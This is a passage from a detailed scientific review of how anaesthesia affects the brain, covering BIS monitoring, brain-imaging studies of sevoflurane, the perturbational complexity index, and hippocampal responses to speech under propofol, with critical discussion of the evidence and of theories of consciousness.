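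Machine learning can combine many measures, but its training data limit it. In *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness*, Tacke, Kochs and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to tell responsive moments from unresponsive ones using features of the EEG and of the brain's responses to sounds. The recordings came from patients on sevoflurane or propofol who squeezed a hand on request until they stopped responding. After intubation, with one forearm isolated from the muscle relaxant, the researchers let the patients become responsive again before surgery.

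Combining measures into one index improved prediction little, if at all. Performance was scored by prediction probability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In cross-validation, the best combination reached 0.935, against 0.913 for permutation entropy alone. In ten patients held back for a final test, the combined index scored 0.921 and permutation entropy 0.935. With another random set of ten, the index scored 0.844 and the best single measure 0.840.

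Permutation entropy was the strongest single measure in the cross-validation, but it was among those that failed on Halder's paralysed volunteers. The two teams computed it over different frequency ranges, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a measure that scores well on a mixture of paralysed and unparalysed patients is evidently not guaranteed to work during paralysis. Even a better algorithm could not learn to recognise dreams if it were trained on hand squeezes, because dreaming and unconscious patients would be given the same label.

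### The case for using a monitor

Defenders of BIS can cite B-Aware, in which monitoring reduced awareness during surgery, as evidence that paralysis does not make BIS useless in practice. The blog post lists at least six trials in which monitoring reduced awareness, and notes that they allowed muscle relaxants. Its table also includes Avidan's two trials, which found no reduction but, as the post correctly notes, had no untreated control group.

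The post also cites studies in which a relaxant barely changed BIS in people already anaesthetised to a score of 40 to 50. At that depth the forehead muscles have little activity for the relaxant to suppress, so it may have contributed little to a paralysed patient's score of 45. These studies don't show whether the score would rise in time if that patient began to wake. The post proposes a trial that could answer this by comparing awareness with and without a monitor in patients who stay deeply paralysed from induction until they wake.

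Monitoring is better value for high-risk patients than in ordinary surgery. Humphreys prices a BIS sensor at around $45, so on B-Aware's figures it takes about $6,000 of sensors to prevent one case of awareness in high-risk patients. In ordinary surgery, where about one patient in 800 remembers something, it would take about $36,000 even with a perfect monitor. Medtronic, which makes the monitor, advertises other benefits in *BIS monitoring system*, including up to 38% less anaesthetic and up to 29% less delirium after surgery, but these are the best results and not what a typical hospital should expect.

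Depth-of-anaesthesia monitors are most useful during intravenous anaesthesia, because there is no exhaled vapour for an alarm to measure. If a propofol line comes loose under the surgical drapes, the pump keeps running and its display looks normal, but the EEG will change. Schuller and Ly are critical of the index but still recommend it as an alarm for this purpose. They would keep the dose within established limits, check the equipment if the index changes without explanation, and look at the EEG itself before trusting the index. They advise against lowering the dose just because the index looks reassuring.

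A teaching case in Kaiser, Knapp and colleagues (2021), *Das quantifizierte EEG im elektroenzephalogrammbasierten Monitoring während Allgemeinanästhesie*, shows what the EEG waveform can add. A 58-year-old man is having bowel surgery on 0.8 MAC of sevoflurane, an ordinary dose, when his blood pressure falls to 65/35 and his EEG shows burst suppression. The anaesthetist gives a drug to raise the pressure and lowers the sevoflurane to 0.6 MAC, and the pressure recovers.

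Later the surgeon opens the abdomen and the alpha rhythm vanishes until the man receives more opioid, as in the woman having gallbladder surgery. When heavy bleeding forces the anaesthetist to lower the sevoflurane to 0.4 MAC, alpha disappears again, but it speeds up first, as it does when the anaesthetic is wearing off. The anaesthetist raises the dose slightly and adds midazolam, and the man wakes with no memory of the operation.

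## What brain scans show as responsiveness is lost

An EEG monitor on the forehead picks up little from the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain, but two kinds of scan can measure activity there. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a radioactive tracer and measure where it collects. A tracer that resembles glucose shows how much glucose each region has been using, and radioactively labelled water shows blood flow. Functional MRI needs no tracer and tracks the blood's oxygen level, which changes over a few seconds as nearby neurons become more or less active. When the signals from two regions tend to rise and fall together, researchers call the regions functionally connected, although this does not prove that either region communicates with the other.

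Because functional MRI measures blood and not neurons, a drug's effects on blood vessels can distort it. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* gives this as a reason for caution when comparing anaesthetics. Sources disagree on how sevoflurane changes blood flow. *Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness* describes flow as rising with dose, while *Human neural correlates of sevoflurane-induced unconsciousness* (Palanca, Avidan and Mashour, 2017) reviews PET measurements in which it fell across the cortex. In *Coherence of BOLD signal and electrical activity in the human brain*, Golkowski, Ranft and colleagues compared the MRI signal with the EEG during burst suppression and found that it moved in the opposite direction to the bursts only at the back of the head.

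### Separating the drug from the state

Most early studies scanned people awake and then again under anaesthesia. In 2002, for example, Kaisti and colleagues measured blood flow in volunteers breathing no sevoflurane and then 2%, 3% and 4%. At about 1 MAC, flow had fallen markedly in the thalamus and in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. This design makes it hard to separate changes linked to unresponsiveness from the drug's other effects, because the drug acts on many targets in the brain, some of which may have nothing to do with consciousness.

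These other effects are not small. In one study that Palanca and colleagues list, 16 volunteers were only sedated, on 0.5% sevoflurane, but their visual cortex, thalamus and hippocampus already responded less than usual during a task.

One solution is to hold the dose steady while responsiveness varies. The Turku researchers did this with propofol and dexmedetomidine by waking men during a constant infusion, but this is difficult with sevoflurane because people near the threshold tend to move in the scanner. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia with Propofol*, Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023) instead gave many people the same dose, chosen so that about half would stop responding, and compared those who stopped with those who did not.

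### The equal-dose experiment

The experiment included 160 healthy men aged 18 to 30. The researchers randomly assigned 40 each to propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, 20 to S-ketamine (called esketamine in the BIS trials) and 20 to salt water. The sevoflurane group had an end-tidal concentration of 0.9%, about a third of MAC at that age.

After 20 minutes at the target dose, each man received an injection of radioactive glucose. Active brain cells take up this tracer and cannot break it down or release it, so it builds up where the brain has been using fuel. For the next 40 minutes the researchers kept the dose constant and, every two and a half minutes, played a recorded request to press two handles twice. They then stopped the drug, woke the man if necessary, interviewed him and put him in the scanner. The scan therefore showed activity from the anaesthetised period, although he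 was awake when they took it.

Many men drifted in and out of responsiveness. The brain also takes up more tracer soon after the injection than later, so the early minutes count for more in the final image. To allow for both, the researchers estimated what share of each man's tracer had entered his brain while he was responding. They classed him as responsive if the share was more than 40% and unresponsive if it was less than 20%, and they left out anyone in between.

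For sevoflurane, this gave 30 unresponsive men, 5 responsive and 5 unclassified. The dose was evidently too high to split the group in half, so the comparison depends on only five responsive men. But the average concentration was 0.90% in the responsive men and 0.91% in the unresponsive ones, so the dose can hardly explain a difference between them. The match was poorer for propofol, where the unresponsive men had about 15% more drug in their blood.

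With the salt-water group included, the researchers could make three comparisons for sevoflurane:

| Comparison | What differs | Where glucose use was lower in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water and responsive on sevoflurane | The drug | Several areas at the back of the cortex (posterior cingulate, precuneus, inferior parietal and occipital) |
| Responsive and unresponsive on sevoflurane | The state | Thalamus, cerebellum, and parts of the right temporal lobe and nearby deep structures |
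| Salt water and unresponsive on sevoflurane | Both | Thalamus, the same areas at the back of the cortex, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |

Much of the cortical suppression that earlier studies had linked to unconsciousness was therefore already present in men who were still pressing the handles. The additional change in unresponsive men was mainly in the thalamus. Propofol gave a similar result. When Kantonen and colleagues combined the results for sevoflurane, propofol and dexmedetomidine, the largest reduction was in the central medial nucleus of the thalamus, a small group of cells connected to wide areas of the cortex.

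The result is weaker for dexmedetomidine. In the whole-brain analysis, the thalamic difference appeared only when the researchers did not correct for testing thousands of places. Responsive men on dexmedetomidine also had lower thalamic activity than men on salt water. The way the researchers sorted the men may partly explain this. The typical "responsive" man on this drug had taken up only about half his tracer while responding, so his scan blended the responsive and unresponsive states.

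S-ketamine did not fit the pattern. Unresponsive men on the drug had no less thalamic activity than responsive ones, and a weak difference in the parietal cortex was towards higher activity. The comparison included only 17 men, so it could have missed a modest thalamic effect. Still, nothing in the data suggests that losing contact with one's surroundings requires an underactive thalamus.

A man who stops responding at 0.9% sevoflurane may have a more sensitive brain than one who still responds at that dose, and if so he might show more of every effect of the drug, whether or not it relates to responsiveness. But greater sensitivity should also have meant more suppression in the cortical areas that the drug affects, and the researchers found no significant difference there. This makes the thalamic result more convincing, but five responsive men are too few to rule out a cortical difference,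 particularly in the prefrontal cortex, where glucose use was clearly reduced only in the unresponsive group. The researchers also adjusted each scan for the person's overall brain metabolism, so the maps would largely miss a further drop that affected the whole cortex evenly.

### What the unresponsive men reported

The researchers managed to interview 11 of the 30 unresponsive men on sevoflurane. Five of the 11 (45%) described an experience that did not come from their surroundings, such as a dream. With so few interviews, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. For propofol, 4 of 11 described such an experience, and for dexmedetomidine, 15 of 18 did. None of the unresponsive men on S-ketamine was fit to be interviewed straight after the infusion.

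The thalamic difference therefore distinguishes people who were connected to their surroundings from people who were not. It does not show whether someone was having experiences, because the "disconnected" group included both men who reported dreams and men who remembered nothing, and the researchers did not compare their scans. If some of the men were dreaming during the 40 minutes, experience can occur while the thalamus is less active.

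Kantonen and colleagues argue that frequent reports of experience after low-metabolism states count against the idea that experience needs high metabolism. Ketamine has encouraged that idea because it leaves the brain's metabolism high and produces many such reports. The argument has some force, but a scan that averages metabolism over 40 minutes is hard to match with a dream that may have begun as the anaesthetic was wearing off. The 11 men interviewed may also have been the ones who woke most easily.

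The interviews were an even weaker check on whether the men had been disconnected. No unresponsive man reported hearing or feeling anything from outside, and the researchers counted all 30 men on sevoflurane as disconnected, including the 19 they had not interviewed. Yet the responsive men had been obeying a recorded voice, and only one of them, who had received S-ketamine, remembered anything external. An unresponsive man who had heard the voice would probably have forgotten it too. In practice, the label "disconnected" depends on the men not having pressed the handle.

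### Scans at surgical and deeper doses

In *Neural Correlates of Sevoflurane-induced Unconsciousness Identified by Simultaneous Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Ranft, Golkowski and colleagues (2016) studied much higher doses in Munich. They recruited 20 men aged 20 to 36 and scanned them awake, then at the roughly 4.4% sevoflurane needed for burst suppression, then at 3%, then at 2%, and finally 45 minutes into recovery. They recorded MRI and EEG together for nearly 12 minutes in each condition. Sixteen men completed all five scans.

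The team also tried a lighter dose, twice the concentration at which each man had stopped squeezing a hand, but most of the men moved or could not tolerate the airway device. The lowest dose in the data is therefore 2%, more than twice the concentration at which three quarters of the Turku men were unresponsive. Unlike the Turku experiment, this one cannot separate the drug's effects from changes tied to unresponsiveness, because nobody was both responsive and on a substantial dose. Checking whether a change reverses on recovery helps little, because the drug has mostly gone by then. The scans can still show which changes are unnecessary for unresponsiveness. If a measure looks normal at 2% and changes only at 3%, that change cannot explain why a man on 2% does not answer.

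Ranft and colleagues found that sevoflurane weakened connections within the frontal cortex and between the thalamus and cortex. A 2% concentration affected networks involved in attention and inward thought, while the networks for sight and hearing persisted to higher doses.

In 2021, *Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness* analysed scans of 15 of these men in a different way. The brain's pattern of connections shifts from minute to minute, so the researchers cut each scan into overlapping windows of about 40 seconds. They sorted these into "integrated" windows, in which regions connect widely with regions outside their own group, and "segregated" windows, in which regions connect mostly within their group. The men spent 66% of the time in the integrated type when awake, and about as long at 2% sevoflurane, although they were deeply unresponsive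 at that dose. The proportion fell only at 3% and in burst suppression, so the balance between the two types follows the dose rather than the loss of responsiveness.

The properties of the integrated windows were a better guide. One is the network's small-world propensity, which is high when neighbouring regions form tight clusters and any two regions are still only a few steps apart:

φ = 1 − √[(ΔC² + ΔL²) ÷ 2]

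Here ΔC measures how far clustering falls short of that in a regular grid, and ΔL measures how far the paths between regions exceed those in a random network. Both run from 0 to 1. For example, φ is about 0.55 when ΔC is 0.6 and ΔL is 0.2. In the integrated windows, φ was reduced at every dose and recovered after waking. In the segregated windows, it was back to normal at 2%.

The reduction came entirely from weaker clustering. Paths between regions moved closer to the ideal, which is hard to reconcile with the usual account that anaesthesia leaves local processing intact and cuts long-distance communication. The study also proposed the diversity of connection strengths in the integrated windows as a marker of lost consciousness. This is harder to accept, because diversity did not differ significantly between waking and burst suppression, the deepest state.

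### Brain "fingerprints"

Each person's pattern of functional connections is distinctive enough to identify them. Luppi, Golkowski and colleagues (2025), in *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity across individuals*, tested whether this remains true under sevoflurane, using the same 15 men. They correlated each man's first waking scan with every man's later scans. When the later scans were from recovery, they identified the right man 93% of the time. A man's two scans had an average correlation of 0.60, which was 0.19 higher than his correlation with other men. When the later scans were taken under anaesthesia, the correlation between a man's own scans fell to 0.37, which was only 0.07 higher than his correlation with other men.

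Some of this drop is expected, because a waking scan should resemble another waking scan more than an anaesthetised one. But two anaesthetised scans of the same man were also less alike than two waking ones, and the fingerprint became weaker as the dose increased. Tripling the data by pooling all three anaesthetised scans did not restore it. The loss was greatest in the association areas of the cortex, which combine information from many sources, and smallest in areas for vision and movement. Propofol had a similar effect in a separate group of 16 volunteers.

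The researchers also compared each moment of brain activity with 123 standard maps of brain activity during particular mental tasks, drawn from more than 14,000 experiments. The best match became poorer as sevoflurane deepened. Luppi and colleagues speculate that anaesthesia suppresses the private stream of thought that makes one resting brain different from another. But nobody asked the men in these scans what they were thinking, and the best-match result did not hold for propofol. On one statistical scale, brain connections also became more like those of macaque monkeys, most of all during burst suppression. This is some evidence of which regions the drug affects, but little evidence of what the men were experiencing.

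The Munich scans can be grouped by the lowest dose at which each measure clearly changed:

| Lowest dose | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2% | Connections in the frontoparietal network and the front of the default mode network; small-world propensity of the integrated windows; connections between thalamus and cortex, and fingerprints, both of which weakened further at higher doses |
| 3% | Connections in the rear of the default mode network and in the visual network; time spent in the integrated type; small-world propensity and diversity of the segregated windows |
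| Burst suppression | Connections in the auditory network |

The measures in the top row could still explain why the men did not respond. Those that kept weakening in men who were already unresponsive must also reflect the dose of anaesthetic, unless deeper anaesthesia removes something else that a hand-squeeze test cannot detect.

MRI results at lower doses are less consistent. In nine volunteers on 1.2% sevoflurane, the default mode network and a network that directs attention to outside events lost connectivity, both internally and with the thalamus. An earlier study of 14 people at 1% found no change in the default mode network, and the Munich team found no significant change in the attention network even at 2%. Palanca and colleagues suggest that movement in the scanner and methods of analysis may explain some of the conflicts, and conclude that there is no agreement on which network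 matters most.

### Signals from front to back

EEG tracks changes within milliseconds, so researchers can use it to estimate which brain region leads and which follows. In *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity Is a Neurophysiologic Correlate*, Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011) recorded EEG from 18 surgical patients before and during anaesthesia, nine on propofol and nine on sevoflurane. Signals from the back of the brain to the front (feedforward) are thought to carry sensory information, and those from front to back (feedback) to help select that information and place it in context.

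Their more sensitive measure was transfer entropy, which expresses how much the recent past of the frontal signal helps to predict the parietal one:

Transfer entropy = H(next parietal value, given the parietal past) − H(next parietal value, given the parietal and frontal past)

H is the uncertainty that remains. If the frontal signal adds nothing, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. In awake patients, feedback was stronger than feedforward. Under either drug it weakened until the two were about equal, and in the recovery room it was stronger again. Feedforward also fell once patients were anaesthetised. A second method showed the same general pattern, but its results varied too much between patients to be significant for each drug alone.

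Later studies found the same loss of front-to-back signalling with denser electrodes, and with ketamine. This is an advantage over reduced thalamic activity, which does not occur with S-ketamine. But the evidence comes from comparing awake people with anaesthetised ones, so it has the problem that the Turku experiment was designed to avoid. Ku and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot show whether one region is driving another or a third is driving both. If a rhythm from the thalamus reached the frontal cortex slightly before it reached the parietal cortex, transfer entropy could wrongly indicate frontal feedback.

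In a small EEG study from 2015, which Palanca and colleagues also review, researchers raised sevoflurane by 0.2 percentage points at a time until volunteers stopped squeezing an object on request. All seven people they analysed stopped at 0.8% or less. Across the group, the alpha rhythm stayed strongest at the back of the head, and only three people showed any shift towards the front. The strong frontal alpha of surgical anaesthesia, which Pavone's volunteers developed at 2.8%, is therefore probably a sign of a higher dose and not of losing responsiveness. However, the timing between alpha waves at the front and back became less consistent in all seven people.

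### Thalamus or cortex

Evidence for the role of the thalamus comes from experiments that intervene in the brain as well as from scans. The rats that righted themselves while still breathing sevoflurane had received nicotine in the central medial thalamus, the same nucleus where the Turku scans showed the largest reduction. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*, analysed scans of two macaques on a continuous infusion of propofol. Electrical stimulation of the centromedian thalamus woke the animals during the infusion, but stimulation of another part of the thalamus did not. Centromedian stimulation also reversed a change that the researchers had found in the cortex of anaesthetised people, monkeys and mice, in which each region's activity becomes less predictable from its own recent past.

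These experiments show that activity in the central thalamus can cause waking, but not that anaesthetics work by shutting that region down. An alarm clock can wake a sleeper, but they did not fall asleep because it was silent. A drop in thalamic metabolism could also start in the cortex, because the thalamus receives a great many signals from it and uses less fuel when it receives fewer.

Which part of the thalamus matters is also unsettled. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026) examined seven divisions of the thalamus in 16 volunteers on propofol. It found the largest change in connections with the cortex in the pulvinar, which lies well behind the central medial nucleus. The volunteers received more propofol than the Turku men and the comparison was with waking, so the drug itself may have caused part of the change, rather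 than the loss of responsiveness. Different analyses of the same scans can also give different results. The 2021 analysis of the Munich data found no consistent loss of connections between the thalamus and cortex, only a loss between the front and rear of the left thalamus.

Current evidence favours the thalamus over the cortex as a site where sevoflurane disconnects people from their surroundings, because the difference in the thalamus remained when the dose was equal and because stimulating it can restore behaviour. The decisive change could still happen in the cortex, with the thalamus failing as part of the same loop. Measuring frontal-to-parietal feedback in people on the same fixed dose of sevoflurane, some of them still responding, would show whether the loss of this feedback is tied to unresponsiveness or is only an effect of the drug.

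## How the anaesthetised brain reacts to pulses, tones and speech

Researchers can test whether one brain region affects another by stimulating the brain and recording what follows. Recordings of a resting brain cannot prove such an effect. A magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex directly. Researchers can also play sounds to see how far the signal travels through the brain of someone who does not respond.

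### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how varied and widespread the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Casali and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* outlines the calculation:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. Researchers repeat this many times.
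2. About 60 scalp electrodes record the EEG for 300 milliseconds after each pulse.
3. A computer model estimates which patches of cortex produced the signal. A statistical test then marks each patch at each moment with 1 if the pulse changed its activity and 0 if not, giving a large grid of ones and zeros.
4. A compression method, Lempel-Ziv, counts how many distinct pieces it takes to describe the grid.
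5. Researchers normalise the count for the size of the grid and its proportion of ones.

The formula is

PCI = c × log₂ L ÷ (L × H)

where c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), with p the proportion of ones. Dividing by H stops a grid from scoring low merely because it contains few ones.

The Lempel-Ziv method reads a string from left to right. Each piece continues for as long as it copies something earlier in the string (the copy may overlap itself) and ends with the first digit that breaks the copy. Here are two strings of 16 digits, each half ones:

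- Repetitive: 0 | 1 | 01010101010101
- Irregular: 0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 111 | 0101

The repetitive string needs three pieces, because everything after the second digit repeats what came before. The irregular string needs six. With L = 16 and H = 1, the scores are 3 × 4 ÷ 16 = 0.75 and 6 × 4 ÷ 16 = 1.5. Only the ratio of the two scores matters here, because the scale is meant for very large grids, where random data score about 1.

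A brain can score low because the response stays close to the coil, or because it spreads widely but looks much the same everywhere. Random noise is also hard to compress, but averaging the responses to many pulses and testing for significance remove most activity that the pulses did not cause.

### The 0.31 cutoff

Casarotto and colleagues (2016) established the usual cutoff of 0.31. They began with 102 healthy volunteers and 48 patients with brain injuries, all of whom could say whether they had been having experiences. People who were awake, or who reported dreams after REM sleep or ketamine, all scored above 0.31. Those who reported no experiences after non-REM sleep, midazolam, xenon or propofol all scored at or below it.

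Researchers then tried the cutoff on other patients. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed inconsistent but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state also scored above it, and some of them may have had experiences they could not show.

Sarasso and colleagues (2015) made 18 volunteers unresponsive with propofol, xenon or ketamine, six on each drug. With propofol the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stayed local, and with xenon it was a large, simple wave that spread widely, so the perturbational complexity index (PCI) was low for both. With ketamine the response remained about as complex as in waking. Afterwards the ketamine volunteers described vivid dreams, while the others reported nothing.

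These results fit the idea that PCI detects experience, but the dreamers and non-dreamers were also on different drugs or in different stages of sleep. PCI might have separated those brain states without detecting experience. The propofol volunteers reported their experiences as they woke, and could have forgotten a dream by then. A better test would compare people who did and did not dream on the same drug.

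### Complexity and dreams on the same drug

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures to capture*, gave propofol to 20 volunteers aged 19 to 30, adjusting each person's dose until only a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle would rouse them. They then delivered up to 300 pulses, recorded a further minute of resting EEG, woke the volunteer and asked "What did you experience?" and "Did you experience anything?" They did this up to three times per person.

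Volunteers reported an experience after 24 of 52 awakenings, reported having none after 5, and gave no usable answer after 23. One recalled being "part of that wolf pack". Those who answered could usually repeat five words and seldom invented answers to trick questions, so confusion is a less likely source of the reports.

The researchers used a faster version of the index, PCI-st. It splits the response into its main components and compares how often each one switches between states before and after the pulse. PCI-st has a different scale, so the 0.31 cutoff does not apply. They also calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resting EEG. The last three rows are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

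| State | PCI-st | Complexity of resting EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, eyes open | – | 0.325 |
| Awake, eyes closed | 53.6 | 0.309 |
| Sedated, average | 22.1 | 0.274 |
| Sedated, experience reported | 21.7 | 0.278 |
| Sedated, no usable answer | 21.7 | 0.272 |
| Sedated, no experience reported | 27.3 | 0.270 |

Both measures clearly separated waking from sedation. Neither differed significantly between volunteers who reported an experience and those who reported none, and PCI-st was, if anything, higher in the second group. Closing the eyes accounted for nearly a third of the fall in resting complexity between alert waking and sedation. Relaxed muscles may account for some of the rest, since Halder's awake volunteers lost complexity when they were paralysed.

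Five reports of no experience are too few to show that complexity is unrelated to dreaming. The pulses used to measure PCI-st also took about ten minutes and stopped a minute before the awakening, so a dream in the last few seconds might not have affected the score. Bajwa and colleagues cite a sleep study by Nieminen and colleagues in which dreamers and non-dreamers differed in their responses to pulses just before waking, but not to earlier pulses.

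The 24 positive reports are informative even without a comparison group, because these people described experiences despite scores in the range researchers usually associate with unconsciousness, and their resting EEG was recorded in the minute before they woke. A high PCI in an unresponsive patient is therefore good evidence of experience, but a low PCI is only weak evidence that the patient has none.

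### Evidence for sevoflurane

None of these human experiments used sevoflurane, and the closest evidence comes from rats. Arena and colleagues (2021) stimulated rats' brains through implanted electrodes and found that the response was complex when the rats were awake but far simpler under sevoflurane or propofol. This agrees with the mouse experiments in which sevoflurane weakened and delayed the cortex's response to stimulation of the thalamus.

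The 40-year-old man would therefore probably have a low PCI during his operation. But this would not show that he was having no experience, because people on propofol can report dreams after a low score, and rats have no way to report them.

### Tones and patterns

Unlike a magnetic pulse, a sound carries information about the surroundings. In *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* (2025), Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues studied how much of a sound the brain analyses by recording from electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the brains of 11 patients with epilepsy. Seven patients received dexmedetomidine and five were recorded during a daytime sleep, with one patient in both groups.

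The patients heard groups of five vowels. In some groups the fifth vowel differed from the first four, a change that the brain can detect within a fraction of a second. The researchers also made one kind of group four times as common as the other. To notice the rare kind, the brain must track a pattern over many seconds. A group of five identical vowels can be surprising if most groups end with a different vowel.

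Brain responses to the rare groups dropped sharply at doses at which patients were still responsive. Responses to a fifth vowel that differed from the rest of its group also weakened, but they disappeared outside the auditory cortex only when patients stopped responding, and continued within it even then. Sleep had a similar effect, and so did propofol in the team's earlier work.

The loss of the long-term response cannot be a marker of unconsciousness, because it happened in people who could still answer. They may have stopped following the pattern. The short-term response also shrank until it was confined to the auditory cortex. That change is a better candidate, but it was linked to the loss of responsiveness, and unresponsive patients may still be conscious. Nourski and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could have been dreaming.

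### Recording from the hippocampus during surgery

Katlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, found that the hippocampus still responds to tones and speech under propofol. This structure deep in the temporal lobe helps to form memories and is many steps removed from the ears. If responses to sound were confined to the auditory cortex under anaesthesia, the hippocampus should receive little of what a patient hears.

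Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia, but it may not remember* describes a study of seven patients who were having part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. Surgeons removed the outer tissue to reach the hippocampus, then paused for up to half an hour while the team inserted a thin probe with hundreds of recording sites, which can record many individual neurons at once. The patients later did not remember the sounds the team had played.

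Three patients heard tones, but only two heard the full, balanced version. It consisted of 300 tones, one every one to three seconds. Either the low or the high tone made up 80% and the other 20%, and the two swapped halfway through so that a neuron that simply responded more to the high tone would not be mistaken for one that responded to rare tones.

About 70% of the neurons responded to tones. When a referee objected that the statistical threshold was lenient, the team tried a much stricter one (p < 0.001), and 28.5% of the neurons still met it, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance.

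The signal for rarity was much weaker. A classifier given the neurons' activity correctly identified which of the two tones had played about 65% of the time, but whether the tone was rare at best 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The rarity result was significant for the two patients combined but not for one of them alone. Accuracy for rarity reached 62% with slower electrical signals recorded around the probe.

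The classifier became better at picking out rare tones over about ten minutes, and the first version of the paper called this learning. The referees suggested that the anaesthetic might instead have become lighter, the probe might have lost some neurons and gained others, or the neurons might have adapted, responding less and less to a repeated sound. The team replied that its software had detected no change in the neurons and that the anaesthetist was keeping the depth steady, but it had no access to the patients' BIS records. It replaced "learning" with "plasticity" in the title and accepted that simple adaptation could explain part of the change. "Learning" would be too strong a word for a small effect in two patients.

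### Word meaning and grammar

The speech results are stronger. Four patients listened to podcast stories while the team recorded 375 neurons. The researchers represented each word's meaning as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, so "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "pen". They used these lists to predict how strongly each neuron would fire, then checked the predictions on words they had held back. The predictions were better than chance in all four patients. Neurons also distinguished nouns from verbs, and often responded to several categories of meaning.

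Firing also depended on how surprising a word was in its context. The researchers estimated this with the language model GPT-2, as

Surprisal = −log (probability of the word, given the words before it)

Of the 375 neurons, 246 showed a significant relationship between surprisal and firing. The average correlation was only 0.06, so surprisal explained well under 1% of the variation in a typical neuron's firing. The team played the same podcasts to ten awake patients, three of whom also took part in the surgical recordings. Their average correlation was 0.04, across 356 neurons, so the effect was no smaller under anaesthesia than in waking.

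One referee had asked for awake patients because the decoding might have relied on hidden regularities in speech. If speakers tend to pause after nouns, for instance, a neuron sensitive to pauses would appear to recognise nouns. Similar results in awake people do not exclude this, because the same regularities were present in both recordings. The relationship with word meaning is harder to explain this way, but the timing and sound of the words may have contributed to it.

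The claim that the hippocampus predicts upcoming words needs the most caution. Technology Networks' *Unconscious Brains Can Still Process Language*, a republished press release from Baylor College of Medicine, quotes the senior researcher Sameer Sheth as saying that the brain "appears to anticipate what comes next in a story". The team showed that activity during one word carries information about the next few. Neighbouring words are related, so a neuron that responds to "dog" gives a clue that "barked" may follow, even if nothing in the brain is anticipating it. In the referee exchange, Katlowitz and colleagues accept that their results do not necessarily imply active prediction.

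Nature corrected the paper in June 2026 and again on 1 September, with *Author Correction* (2026). The numbers in the referee exchange predate both corrections, so the corrected paper takes precedence wherever they differ.

### Two ways to read the speech results

The team concludes that the brain can process language without consciousness. People who are awake do something similar when they monitor a nearby conversation without attending to it. Unconscious language processing would also explain why some patients, as the anaesthetist Janna Helfrich told Scientific American, recognise words from their operation more often than chance without remembering hearing them.

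Alternatively, the patients may have been conscious and hearing the stories. That they didn't remember them is little evidence against this, since propofol impairs memory. Their anaesthetists kept BIS between 45 and 60, but patients in the 2017 forearm study who squeezed a hand on command averaged 52 to 54. The awake and anaesthetised recordings also matched closely, as one would expect if both groups were listening.

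The first reading is more likely because the results held in all four patients. In the forearm studies of ordinary surgery, young adults had the highest rate of response to command after intubation, at 11%. If each of the four patients independently had an 11% chance of being connected, the chance that all four were connected would be about 1 in 7,000. This is only a rough guide because connectedness may be more common than hand squeezing. A more direct test would be to play a story to patients with one forearm free of muscle relaxant and compare how well the hippocampus follows speech in those who squeeze and those who don't.

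Even if the patients processed the stories unconsciously, they could have been dreaming about something else. The recordings are therefore evidence about whether a patient was aware of the operating room, but they can't establish whether the patient was having any experience at all. They also weaken the inference that other unresponsive people are aware of a sentence when their brains respond to its meaning, because such a response is not enough to show awareness.

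### What three theories imply

In **global workspace theory**, information becomes conscious when a network linking distant parts of the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, speech and planning. Local processing can be sophisticated and still unconscious, so the theory is compatible with a hippocampus that responds to word meaning, provided the information isn't shared more widely. Sheth's team leans towards the similar view that consciousness depends on coordination across regions. Yet some coordination must have survived, because other parts of the brain had to turn the sounds into words before the hippocampus could respond to their meaning. Supporters would have to specify how much more sharing is needed for a word to become conscious.

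The loss of responses to rare vowel groups also fits the theory if patients had stopped making the pattern available across the brain but were still conscious of other things. Dreams at low complexity are harder to reconcile with the theory, because a dream with a story and characters should also involve sharing information widely across the brain.

**Integrated information theory** identifies consciousness with a physical property of a system, the amount of information it generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately, written Φ (phi). Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so researchers designed PCI as a rough substitute, since a high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied. Sarasso's ketamine result is the kind of evidence that would support the theory. Bajwa's result is harder to reconcile with it, although Bajwa and colleagues suggest that the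 measures may be too coarse to capture Φ, or that experience during sedation may be degraded but not absent. If the first suggestion is right and low PCI does not mean low Φ, then PCI's successes also provide less support for the theory.

The hippocampal recordings hardly test this theory, because the information an observer can learn about a word from a neuron's firing is different from the information the whole brain integrates. A region could carry a great deal of the first kind while contributing nothing to experience.

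**Recurrent processing theory** holds that experience arises when later sensory areas send signals back to earlier ones. On this view, a single sweep of activity inwards from the senses can sort sounds into categories without any experience of them. Ku's finding that anaesthetics weaken signals from the front of the brain to the back broadly fits this, though feedback within sensory areas is more central to the theory. A probe in the hippocampus cannot show whether such feedback was present.

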